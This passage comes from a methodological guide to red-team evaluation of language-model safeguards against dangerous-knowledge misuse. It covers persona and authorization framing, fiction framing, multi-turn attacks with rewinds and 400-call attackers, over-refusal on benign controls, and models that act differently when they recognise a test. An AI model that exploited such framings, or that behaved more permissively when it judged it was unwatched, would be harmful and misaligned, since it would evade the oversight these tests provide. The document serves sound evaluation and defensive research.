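Stating a purpose raises the rate by 12 points without a profession and by 24 points with one, an average of 18. Stating a profession raises it by 6 points without a purpose and by 18 points with one, an average of 12. An evaluator who compared only the bare request with the full message would see a rise from 10% to 40%. Comparing all four versions splits that 30-point rise into 6 points from the profession alone, 12 from the purpose alone, and 12 that appear only when the persona states both.

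The interaction is the least certain of these figures. If the conversations are independent, its 95% confidence interval is about ±11 points, compared with ±5.5 points for each average effect, so the true interaction could be close to zero. Halving an interval takes four times as many conversations. The interaction also depends on whether the evaluator expresses effects as percentage-point differences or as ratios. Stating a purpose multiplies the rate by 2.2 without a profession and by 2.5 with one, which is nearly the same.

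Every request should appear in all four versions, because otherwise one version may contain easier requests. If the 200 conversations come from 40 requests run five times each, the intervals above are too narrow, because repeated runs of one request count for less than independent requests, just as variants of a seed count for less than independent seeds.

Differences in message length can also skew the comparison. A message that states a profession and a purpose is longer than a bare request, and the model may respond to the presence of extra context rather than to the specific profession or purpose. The evaluator can add irrelevant personal details to the shorter versions to match their length, but those details may also affect the response.

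### How refusals depend on who is asking

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, generated short biographies of users and measured how often GPT-3.5 refused each user's requests. The model was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information when the biography presented the user as younger, female or Asian-American. It also tended to refuse to argue for a political position that the user probably disagreed with.

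Even the American football team that a user supported changed the refusal rate, in some cases about as much as an explicit statement of political ideology. Li and colleagues suggest that the model inferred the user's likely politics from such details and adjusted its refusals accordingly. An evaluator who pads a message with a hobby may therefore be changing a second variable. Using many hobbies, spread evenly across the versions of the message, is safer than choosing one that looks harmless.

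A persona can affect what the model predicts the user will do, how it interprets the request, or both. In an appendix, *Who's asking?* (2024) separates these into one output about the user's likely behavior and another about the nature of the request. In one example, the first output predicted that the user would sell something or ask for personal information, and the second was a general refusal to advise on harmful activities.

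GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and these effects may well have changed direction. Newer evidence in Anthropic's system cards concerns claims about role and permission more than age or gender. In election tests, Sonnet 5 was sometimes more receptive than its predecessor to a sympathetic framing such as authorized red-teaming, although the answers Anthropic reviewed gave no meaningful uplift. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify.

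Whether such an effect is a fault depends on the feature. A difference by age or football team has no justification and means the safeguards protect unevenly. A stated profession can be a reason to answer an ambiguous question more fully, but it is a poor reason to share knowledge that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, because an attacker can claim any profession. In the invented example, the average over the four versions is 22%, but an attacker who finds the best version gets 40%. The evaluator should report the highest rate along with the average.

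Developers can also check identity outside the conversation. Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms, Fable for general use and Mythos with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations apply for Mythos through verification programmes, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes. An evaluator can then test whether users of the general version get help meant for verified organizations just by claiming an identity in the chat.

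Identity effects can also distort comparisons between attacker profiles. If every novice persona is a young woman and every expert an older man, part of the difference in results between novices and experts may come from age and gender. Rotating names, ages and backgrounds across the profiles removes this problem, and takes almost no extra work when a tester model writes the messages.

### Benign controls and the cost of refusing

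Benign controls are useful only if the evaluator reports their results alongside the refusals of harmful requests. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reports both for its coding agent, Claude Code. The test has 61 malicious requests, which the model should refuse, and 61 dual-use or benign security requests, which it should help with. Anthropic ran each request ten times.

| Model | Refused malicious requests | Helped with dual-use and benign requests |
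|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 96.2% | 89.2% |

Sonnet 5 did much better than Sonnet 4.6 on the first column, but it helped with fewer legitimate requests (second column). Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures, so it was clearly better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Choosing between Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 depends on how much worse it is to help an attacker than to turn away a defender.

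Small gaps in the table mean little. If a model starts always answering one malicious request that it used to always refuse, its score falls by 1.6 points, which is more than the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in the first column. Running each request ten times reduces the noise in the model's answers, but the test still has only 61 malicious requests.

Results from later models show why the two rates should be considered together. Among the models Anthropic evaluated for its September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 system card, Opus 5.5 helped most often with dual-use and benign security tasks and refused malicious ones least often. This looks more like a greater willingness to help overall than a better ability to tell attackers from defenders.

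A fall in refusals on real traffic is equally hard to interpret by itself. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, as Anthropic believes, most of the requests no longer blocked were harmless. But a classifier that missed more attacks would also block less, so checking robustness requires tests with harmful requests.

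The balance between the two errors also depends on how common harmful requests are. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with single messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages, once through the API without a system prompt and once with the system prompt of its consumer website. Anthropic reports that the system prompt raised the share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 96.34% to 98.54%, and refusals of benign requests from 0.09% to 0.47%. Suppose, for illustration, that users send 1,000 benign requests on sensitive subjects for every harmful one. The system prompt then prevents 0.022 failures per harmful request and causes 3.8 needless refusals, or about 170 needless refusals for each failure it prevents. That would be hard to justify for most subjects, but it may be easy to justify for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

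A control in which the same persona asks about a harmless process shows whether the persona or the style causes refusals. Another control is a question about topic 1 whose answer anyone may know, such as how the law regulates it. This shows whether the model refuses because of the topic alone. The second control is easy to leave out, but Anthropic found that most of Sonnet 5's additional refusals were on benign questions about explosives, including questions about their safety procedures and regulation.

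Benign controls can be too easy. When a model refuses only 0.09% of them, as Opus 5 did, the test can hardly show whether the next model is better. For the earlier Opus 4.6, Anthropic also had harder versions of both the harmful and the benign single-message tests.

### One message, a fixed script or a conversation

The evaluator also has to decide what happens after the first answer.

| Format | Repeatability | Realism |
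|---|---|---|
| Single message | High, because every model receives the same text | Low for attackers who would follow up |
| Fixed script | High for the user's side, though the model's answers vary | Moderate at best, because later messages may not fit the answers |
| Adaptive conversation | Low, because every conversation takes its own course | Potentially high, if the tester behaves like the persona |

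Testers can easily run thousands of single-message tests, so they suit matched designs and comparisons of many versions of a request. They can't show how a model responds when a persona asks for information one harmless-looking piece at a time.

A fixed script allows several steps, but if the model refuses the first request and the second message asks for more detail about its answer, the rest of the conversation measures how the model handles confusion. A branching script partly solves this by including, at each step, one reply for a refusal, one for a partial answer and one for a question from the model. With four follow-up messages, a separate reply for every possible history would require 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 messages, but 12 are enough if each reply depends only on the model's latest answer.

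In an adaptive conversation, a person or a tester model writes each message in response to the target model's last answer. This most closely resembles a persistent attack, provided the tester stays within the persona's knowledge and patience. However, two target models will face different attacks, which makes them harder to compare.

Longer conversations can reveal weaknesses that single messages miss. Anthropic reports that, on child safety, Opus 5 gave harmless answers to 100% of the single harmful messages through the API but behaved appropriately in only 86% of the longer conversations. The two percentages measure slightly different things, because a single answer passes if it does not facilitate harm, while a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately in every reply. Each reply adds a chance to fail, so a model that behaves appropriately in 98% of its replies would pass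 only 85% of conversations with eight independent replies (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85).

The judge should also record when the model first gave material help and when it first objected. Anthropic observed that in cybersecurity conversations, Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns early, for instance by asking what a piece of software was for before starting work. Sonnet 4.6 more often helped step by step until a clearly harmful step appeared. Both models might refuse that last step, and a judge who looked only at the end would rate them equally, even though Sonnet 4.6 would have given more help by then.

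### How Anthropic builds its multi-turn tests

Anthropic's system cards describe tests in which experts plan the conversation and a model plays the user. For Opus 5, the company's policy experts wrote a specification for each test case that set out the simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote the user's messages from this specification, and Anthropic graded each conversation with a rubric specific to the risk area. The score is the share of conversations in which the target model behaved appropriately throughout.

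This makes the best use of scarce experts, who decide what the attacker wants and tries while a model does the repetitive writing. The result then depends heavily on the tactics in the specification. A persona with a dangerous goal but clumsy tactics will make almost any model look safe. Using one Claude model to test another is also risky because the two may share blind spots. An evaluator could check for this by running some of the specifications with a tester model from another developer.

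The separate rubrics fit the subject better than a single definition of harm would, but Anthropic warns against comparing scores across categories. A model that scored 95% for biological weapons and 90% for cyber would not necessarily be safer in biology. Comparisons within a category are more reliable. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic found an improvement in conversations about biological weapons and a decline in those about surveillance and influence operations. An average over all categories could have hidden both changes.

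Rubrics also contain mistakes and debatable choices. The blogger thezvi, discussing Fable 5.2's somewhat weaker safety scores in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, suspects that the model is often right and the rubric wrong. Evaluators can check this guess by giving the disputed conversations to experts who know neither the model nor the original verdict. If the experts side with the model in most of them, the evaluators should revise the rubric and grade every model again.

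Revising a test makes its old scores obsolete. Before releasing Sonnet 5, Anthropic substantially changed its surveillance tests to keep up with new attacker behaviour, and cautioned that earlier models' scores may differ from those in previous cards. The new results left out Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because Anthropic had withdrawn both models after a US government export control directive. Evaluators who want to keep comparing models should therefore save the old test cases as well as the new ones, in case an earlier model becomes unavailable.

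Anthropic reports each result with and without the consumer website's system prompt. For Opus 5, the prompt improved multi-turn results across the risk areas, and on child safety it raised the score from 86% to 99%. The prompt doesn't always improve scores, though. In figures Anthropic published in June, Sonnet 4.6 scored 92% on child safety without its system prompt and 85% with it. Neither set-up includes the classifiers and other protections Anthropic adds to its products, so the figures describe the model's own behaviour and may overstate how often a real user would succeed.

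In several risk areas, most of Opus 5's failures came from requests that looked benign because the user presented them as a mock-up, fiction or role-play. Anthropic found the model more willing to produce such content than it might have been if the harmful intent had been clearer. A test set with only openly harmful openings would have missed much of this weakness. But failures on fictional requests don't prove that the frame caused them, since those requests may also have been milder. To test this, the evaluator has to send the same request with and without the frame, and add a control in which the fiction is harmless. Otherwise a developer might respond to the failures by making the model refuse harmless fiction, such as crime stories.

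### Turn limits, stopping rules and retries

The success rate in a multi-turn test depends on how long the conversations can run. Suppose the attacker succeeds in 4 of 100 conversations by the first answer, 9 by the fourth, 15 by the eighth and 16 by the twelfth. Publishing the whole series lets readers choose the limit that suits their attacker. Here, it also shows that extending conversations from eight turns to twelve adds only one success. If the rate were still rising at the limit, the evaluator could conclude only that an attacker with more turns would succeed at least that often.

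The stopping rule sets when a conversation ends before the limit, such as after a success, after a set number of refusals, or once both sides are repeating themselves. The evaluator should fix the rule in advance, because a tester model that decides for itself when to stop may give up sooner on a target model that refuses firmly. Part of the difference in results between target models would then come from the tester's unequal effort.

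Stopping a conversation at the first success requires a judge to check every answer, and each check can produce a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and its errors are independent, it will flag about 8% of safe conversations with eight answers (1 − 0.99⁸). A second judge should therefore read the transcript before the conversation counts as a success. Evaluators who want to know how much the model would reveal in total should let the conversation continue past the first success.

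The conversation plan needs a rule for classifier blocks. Help Net Security reports that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.2, another model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). An evaluator testing the whole product can continue the conversation but has to record which model wrote each answer. If the test covers only Fable, the conversation should end at the block.

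"Retry" can mean starting a new conversation, asking for another answer to the same message, or rewinding to an earlier point and trying a different message. Rewinding helps the attacker most, because it removes the refused attempt from the target model's context. It suits a persona whose software controls the whole conversation history, but not one who can only keep typing into the same chat.

Anthropic's internal test of Opus 5's cyber safeguards gave the attacker generous conditions. A helpful-only model played a human red-teamer and could call the target up to 400 times per session. It was told when the safeguards had blocked a request, could rewind the conversation, and had an automatic check to confirm whether it had reached its goal. Even so, the attacker rarely succeeded, according to Anthropic. Among outside companies, Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one task,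 by a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours without completing any, and Gray Swan's automated attacker failed with 150 attempts per task.

Calls, hours and attempts can't be converted into one another, so these figures can't show which test was the hardest to withstand. An evaluator can make results easier to compare by recording messages, new conversations, rewinds, working time and computing cost for every goal. Conversations that break for technical reasons, such as a lost connection, should not count as attempts. The evaluator has to define those reasons before the test starts and repeat only the conversations that break for one of them, because an evaluator may be tempted to call a surprising result a technical fault.

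## Setting difficulty tiers and success criteria

An attacker with 400 tries is harder to withstand than one with five, so an evaluator might put the 400-try attack in the top difficulty tier. That tier might also contain a question that only specialists can answer and a question that looks like ordinary laboratory work. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Three meanings of difficulty

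"Difficulty" can mean how specialised the requested knowledge is, how much skill and effort the attacker applies, or how hard the request is to recognise as harmful.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge | An introductory textbook has the answer | A graduate in the field knows the answer | Mainly people who have done the work know the answer |
| Attacker effort | One message | One conversation with some rewording | Many conversations and purpose-built software |
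| Recognition | The persona states a harmful aim | The aim is unclear | The request resembles legitimate work |

Suppose an evaluator gives 60 scenarios the single label "hard", and each is high on one of these scales and low on the other two. The table gives invented numbers for how often two target models fail.

| What makes the scenario hard | Scenarios | Failures, model A | Failures, model B |
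|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacker effort | 20 | 2 | 14 |
| Recognition | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| All "hard" scenarios | 60 | 18 (30%) | 18 (30%) |

Both models fail 30% of the hard tier, but they need different fixes, which the identical totals don't reveal. Model A's developer has to improve how the model infers intent. Model B gives in when users persist, so its developer might gain more from closing accounts after repeated refusals.

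Greater effort and better disguise help the attacker, but a more specialised question often makes success less likely, because the model may not know the answer. Suppose a model agrees to answer 20% of specialised requests and gets 30% of those answers right, so the attacker succeeds 6% of the time. If the next model agrees just as often but gets 80% right, the rate rises to 16%. A reader who sees only that the hard-tier success rate rose from 6% to 16% would probably blame the safeguards, although the new model is no more willing to answer.

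Attacker effort is the easiest of the three to count, in messages, attempts or hours. One measure UK AISI uses is the time experts need to defeat a model's safeguards, which also depends on their skill and how well they know the model. If they never succeed, the hours they spent are only a lower limit. According to Anthropic, Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Claude Fable 5.1 without getting a working exploit from that model alone, but this doesn't show how much longer the team would have needed.

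### Why Anthropic made harder requests

A tier is saturated when nearly every model handles nearly every scenario in it correctly. This happened to the single-message tests in Anthropic's system cards. By the Claude Opus 4.6 card in February 2026, recent models almost always declined clearly harmful requests and answered benign ones. Anthropic could no longer use these tests to find changes in behaviour or areas for improvement, so it added experimental versions of both sets of requests.

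The original set had about 6,000 handwritten prompts. For the new set, Anthropic generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts in each of 14 policy areas, 140,000 in total, all in English. It then tried several ways of rewriting them, which made the harmful requests less explicit and gave the benign ones elaborate justifications or an academic setting. Of the three scales, the rewriting changed recognition and left attacker effort at a single message.

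| Model | Harmless answers to harder harmful requests | Refusals of original benign requests in English | Refusals of harder benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

The harder harmful requests were only slightly harder. All four models still gave harmless answers more than 98% of the time, so this set was close to saturation from the start. Opus 4.5's lead of 0.1 points over Opus 4.6 was statistically significant because the sample was large, but Anthropic found no meaningful difference in safety when it read the answers.

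The benign requests were more informative. Sonnet 4.5 had one of the lowest refusal rates on the original requests and the highest on the rewritten, harder ones. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long, detailed justification as a possible attempt to fake legitimacy, while Opus 4.6 responded to the question itself and correctly treated it as harmless. The rewriting therefore made the requests harder for Sonnet 4.5 but not for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 did better on the new set than on the original, probably in part because the new set left out high-yield explosives, on which it was more cautious.

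A long justification can cause a refusal by itself, so a benign control needs a justification of the same length as the one in its matching harmful scenario.

Rewriting a harmful request can also make it less harmful. In the example Anthropic published, the new version drops the most explicit statement of the aim. If the rewriter removes too much, the new request may be reasonable to answer, and the evaluator would then count a sensible answer as a failure. To prevent this, a subject expert can grade each rewritten request without seeing the original. Requests that the expert doesn't consider harmful belong among the ambiguous cases.

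### Estimating difficulty from results

Experts can set tiers before any model is tested, and they can explain why a scenario belongs in a given tier. But they can misjudge which scenarios are hard for a model, as Anthropic's nearly saturated "harder" set shows. The alternative is to run the scenarios on several models and infer difficulty from the failures.

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing, does this by placing models and scenarios on the same scale. In its simplest form, the probability that a model fails a scenario is

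1 / (1 + exp(−(*t* − *b*))),

where *t* is the model's susceptibility and *b* is the scenario's difficulty for the attacker. When *t* and *b* are equal, the probability is 50%. If *b* is 2, a model with *t* = 0 fails about 12% of the time and a more susceptible model with *t* = 1 fails about 27% of the time. Software finds the values of *t* and *b* that best explain a whole table of results.

The formula also shows how saturation makes a test less useful for comparing models. The last column of the next table gives the number of independent conversations needed per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the models at the usual 5% significance level.

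| Difficulty for the attacker (*b*) | Failures with *t* = 0 | Failures with *t* = 1 | Conversations needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | about 65 |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | about 105 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | about 1,500 |

The two models differ by the same amount in every row, but it takes many more attempts to detect this difference in scenarios where attackers almost never succeed. Anyone comparing *b* with published figures should check the sign, because *b* measures how hard a scenario is for the attacker, while many researchers use the opposite scale and measure how hard it is for the model to handle safely.

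The simple formula assumes that every scenario responds equally sharply to a change in susceptibility. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models, and rejected it on all eight. Its version of the formula multiplies (*t* − *b*) by a separate number for each item, called its discrimination, which varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. If *b* is 2 and the discrimination is 2, the two models in the example fail 2% and 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, they fail 27% and 38% of the time. *b* alone is therefore not enough to define a tier, because two scenarios with the same *b* can have quite different failure rates.

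Estimating two numbers for every item requires results from many models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models into two halves, the 25 AdvBench items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. A statistical constraint on extreme values raised the figure to 68%. An evaluator with results from only five or six models can't estimate difficulty this finely, and it would be more honest to sort scenarios into two or three broad bands by overall failure rate.

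The estimates also depend on which models were tested. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, warn against treating the estimates as permanent properties of the items. In a test with adaptive conversations, the difficulty estimate *b* depends on the tester model too, because a more skilful tester makes the same scenario easier for the attacker. The estimate combines specialised knowledge, effort and recognition without showing which made the attack difficult.

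A single susceptibility score is questionable too. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests (correlation 0.89). But models that did well on either tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer benign requests that look harmful (correlations from −0.67 to −0.77). One trait explained 47% of the variation across the eight benchmarks and three explained 77%, though Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not clearly decide between two traits and three. An evaluator should at least estimate susceptibility to harmful requests separately from needless refusal.

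Item response theory can separate models near the top of a saturated test, but it can also exaggerate how far apart they are. On a set of 1,000 human-written attacks, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues found that two models with safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9% (43 unsafe responses and one) could still differ by nearly five units on the fitted scale. The difference in frequency is real, but the fitted scale stretches small differences close to 100%, and it doesn't measure whether the 43 responses were dangerous.

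Both groups of researchers also used the estimates to shorten tests. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten items chosen to suit each model predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. Spagliardi and colleagues looked at rankings instead of scores and found that random items did just as well on HarmBench. However the items are picked, a short test that reproduces the full result may no longer cover the risk. For example, if the only scenario about step D of topic 3 separated models poorly, the software would drop it. Scenarios that every model handles correctly don't help compare those models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before fitting. A developer deciding on a release still needs them, because they show what the safeguards stop.

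Unexpected estimates are a good reason to reread a scenario. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the method to flag suspect items in a safety test, and some of these had the wrong answer marked as better. One item asked why brown rice can't speak correct English. The answer marked as better gave the phrase a made-up slang meaning, while the one marked as worse correctly said that the question made no sense.

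For most dangerous-knowledge tests, combining expert labels with pilot results works best. Experts first label each scenario separately for knowledge, effort and recognition. The evaluator then runs a pilot on models outside the comparison and looks for scenarios where the results contradict the labels. If attackers often succeed in a scenario that experts expected the model to handle easily, the experts may have missed something about the wording, or the judge may be counting harmless answers as successes. The evaluator should settle the tiers before the main test, because basing them on the compared models' failures would bias the comparison, just as choosing seeds for those failures would.

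### What counts as a success

All of these estimates treat an answer as either a failure or not, so they depend on what the evaluator counts as a failure. Whether the model refuses or complies is the simplest criterion and the easiest to judge, but it treats very different answers alike. The table grades five invented answers to a question about step B of topic 1.

| Answer | Refusal | Accurate | Specific | Useful to a novice | Useful to someone who has finished step A |
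|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and recommends a safety authority | Yes | – | – | No | No |
| Explains in general what step B is for | No | Yes | No | A little | No |
| Describes step B in detail, with a serious error | No | No | Yes | No | Only if they notice the error |
| Describes step B correctly in specialist terms | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Declines, then correctly describes a neighbouring step | In part | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |

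The choice of success criterion can change the result more than most differences between models do. Suppose 30 of 100 conversations end without a refusal. Of these, 20 contain a specific answer, 12 of the 20 are also accurate, and the persona could use five of the 12. The attack success rate is then 30%, 20%, 12% or 5%, depending on the criterion. Once the judges have scored the conversations, publishing all four figures takes little extra work, and experts need to review only the conversations that pass the simpler checks.

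A graded scale keeps some of this information. *BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to biological misuse requests on four levels. Level 0 is a refusal or a redirection to safety, and level 1 is general educational discussion. A level 2 answer divides the task into abstract steps that nobody could carry out as written. A level 3 answer uses tools or lays out a workflow in a way that suggests a process someone could implement. The researchers tested two AI agents for biological research and three general chatbots, each on ten kinds of request.

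| Level | Agents (20 answers) | Chatbots (30 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |

If every answer above level 0 counts as a success, the success rates are 100% for the agents and 23% for the chatbots. If only level 3 counts, they are 50% and 23%, and the gap shrinks from 77 percentage points to 27. Provatas and colleagues recommend scales like this over treating every non-refusal alike. They also avoid averaging the levels, because the levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. An average of 1.5 could mean that every answer was fairly harmless or that half were refusals and half were at level 3.

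Their results support a weaker conclusion about agents than the totals suggest. Five of the chatbots' seven level 3 answers came from Grok 4.1, which reached that level in half of its tests, as often as either agent. The other two chatbots each reached it once in ten tests. The researchers also drafted many of the prompts with help from Grok 4.1 and the two agents, which may have suited the prompts to those systems. Because they used the public websites, they could not tell whether the agents' planning software or weaker safety instructions caused the difference.

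The scale also measures the form of an answer more than its value. A tool-using agent can reach level 3 with a well-organized workflow that would fail in a laboratory, and the researchers did not test any of the answers. Their threat model assumes a user with little biology training and no laboratory access, who might have little use for even a correct workflow. For a dangerous-knowledge test, an evaluator could keep the four levels and add separate scores for accuracy and usefulness to the persona.

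Judging accuracy requires someone who knows the subject, preferably with a reference answer that experts wrote in advance. Specificity is easier to judge if the criteria list the details that matter, as Gray Swan's weighted rubric for Beam does. To grade usefulness, the judge can ask what the persona could do after reading the answer that they could not do before.

How strict the criteria should be depends on the purpose of the test. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of single harmful requests through the API without a system prompt, almost two points fewer than Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal substances, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical detail meant to reduce harm. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, but Anthropic still counted them as failures because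 it deliberately grades this test strictly to catch a wider variety of possible problems. The remaining 5.33% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model gives serious help to someone dangerous.

Anthropic's new conversation tests for influence operations are similarly strict and count partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful. For dangerous knowledge, this rule suits a persona who is missing only one piece, but if the persona is a novice who needs every step, it would count many conversations as harmful even though they left the attacker no closer to the goal.

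### Who contributed to the success

Attackers can combine several models, so the success criteria should state how much of the result has to come from the target model. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible successes across four tasks in 74 hours of testing Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one success consisted of finding and repairing a vulnerability, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had asked for material that was defensive or educational on its own. Six of those ten produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained a working exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

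Depending on the criterion, Fable 5.1 therefore has 11 failures, ten, four or none. Anthropic chose the criterion that gives none, and expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable's help. This is plausible, and the evaluator could test it by giving the same testers the weaker model alone for the same number of hours. If they succeed as often, Fable contributed little, but if they don't, the pieces it supplied helped more than they appeared to, even though each one complied with the policy.

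Anthropic grades methods for getting past safeguards as well as single answers. It considers how far a method takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many different tasks the method works on, how much human effort it takes to turn the result into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find the method. A low attack success rate could hide a method that is rare but easy to copy, so an evaluator should describe such a method separately.

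### Whether a successful answer helps a real person

Even an accurate, specific answer that suits the persona may not improve the result in practice. Two 2026 studies of novices reached different results depending on what the participants had to do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave people biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Participants with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

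Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, comparing participants who had mid-2025 language models with participants who had only the internet. The primary endpoint was completing a whole laboratory workflow. In the language model group 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not significant.

The laboratory trial is the more direct evidence about practical work, but it can't rule out a benefit. Only nine of its 153 participants completed the workflow, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly nine percentage points worse with a model to six points better. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published by October 2026, so the effect of current models on this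 kind of work is unknown.

A likely reason for the contrast is that laboratory work requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, which a written answer only partly supplies. If so, the result applies more to novices than to the lone researcher, who already has laboratory experience and is stuck on step C. The same answer could make little difference to a novice but a large difference to the researcher. Neither study tested people with that kind of laboratory experience.

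An evaluator can check the success criteria on a smaller scale with the harmless process from the benign controls. The target model gives, say, 20 accounts of the harmless step B, and judges decide which ones meet the criteria. People who fit the persona's profile then attempt the step. Some get an account that met the criteria, some get one that did not, and the rest have only a search engine. If the people whose accounts met the criteria do no better than the others, the criteria do not measure useful help, and the evaluator should revise them before applying them to topic 1. The harmless step must require skills similar to those needed in topic 1, because an easier step would make almost any account look useful.

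## Checking that scenarios are realistic

Even well-chosen success criteria are of little use if the conversation could never have happened outside a test. A scenario needs attacker realism, which means that the persona's goal, questions and behaviour resemble those of a real attacker. It also needs deployment realism, which means that the conversation resembles, from the target model's side, the ones it has with ordinary users, because the model may otherwise detect the difference.

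A scenario can seem real to the model but not match what an attacker would do, or the other way round. Suppose the lone researcher uses an ordinary chat website to ask, in natural language, for something that any graduate in the field could look up. The model has no reason to suspect a test, but an attacker with that training would have no reason to ask. Conversely, if an evaluator copies a documented attacker's messages word for word into a set-up with a placeholder company name and suspiciously tidy tool results, the messages are realistic but the model may suspect a test.

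Even real conversations can look artificial to a model. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real transcripts and asked it which one came from a test. It picked chats with harmful requests more often than ordinary coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A dangerous-knowledge scenario may therefore look like a test because of its subject, even if it is well written.

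### Suspecting a test or suspecting the user

Evaluation awareness is a target model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition appears in some models' reasoning, but it can also affect a model's behavior without appearing there.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish task cues from environment cues. A request for help with a weapon is a task cue. Environment cues include a user who behaves implausibly and tool results that contradict each other. Evaluators can usually remove environment cues, but removing task cues would often remove what they want to test.

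Souly and colleagues argue that task cues do little harm to a test if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. Attacker realism therefore matters for deployment realism too. If real attackers wouldn't make the persona's request, the model may be refusing something that only evaluators ask for.

In misuse tests, a model may refuse a request because it suspects a test or because it suspects the user. The first kind of refusal might disappear in real use, while the second is what the developer wants. The model's stated reasoning doesn't always show which kind it is, because a remark that the user may be "testing" it could refer to an evaluator or to an attacker probing its limits.

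In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that refusal rates vary with the kind of test a model's output mentions. They ran 55 harmful requests 500 times each on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, choosing requests that often led the model to mention being tested. The refusal rate was 34.7% when the output mentioned no test, 42.6% when it mentioned the user testing the model's abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned the user testing the model's boundaries. Part of the gap arises because some requests produced more suspicion than others. Weighting every request equally gives rates of 38.8%, 48.7% and 73.6%.

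Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning to see whether such sentences cause the difference. Their results and discussion sections give opposite directions for the effect, so this experiment can't settle the question.

Discarding every conversation in which the model mentions a test would lower Qwen3-32B's refusal rate from 44.7% to 34.7%. The lower figure is the better estimate of real behaviour only if the model refused in those conversations because it suspected a test. If it was suspicious of the user instead, the evaluator has discarded cases in which the safeguard worked.

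### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Anthropic tried to measure the effect of awareness of being tested directly, by changing a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, researchers recorded the model's activations for pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing and the second described it as having a conversation. The researchers subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction associated with being in a test, then weakened that direction while the model ran. They tried four such directions, along with control directions from pairs of sentences on unrelated subjects, such as a train arriving or leaving.

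In automated conversations that probe for bad behaviour, weakening the testing-versus-conversation direction reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts increased most. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

Anthropic gives two interpretations of this result. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its tests suggest. Alternatively, the model may recognize misuse partly by considering whether it is in a test. It would then do the same with a real attacker, and the test results would hold.

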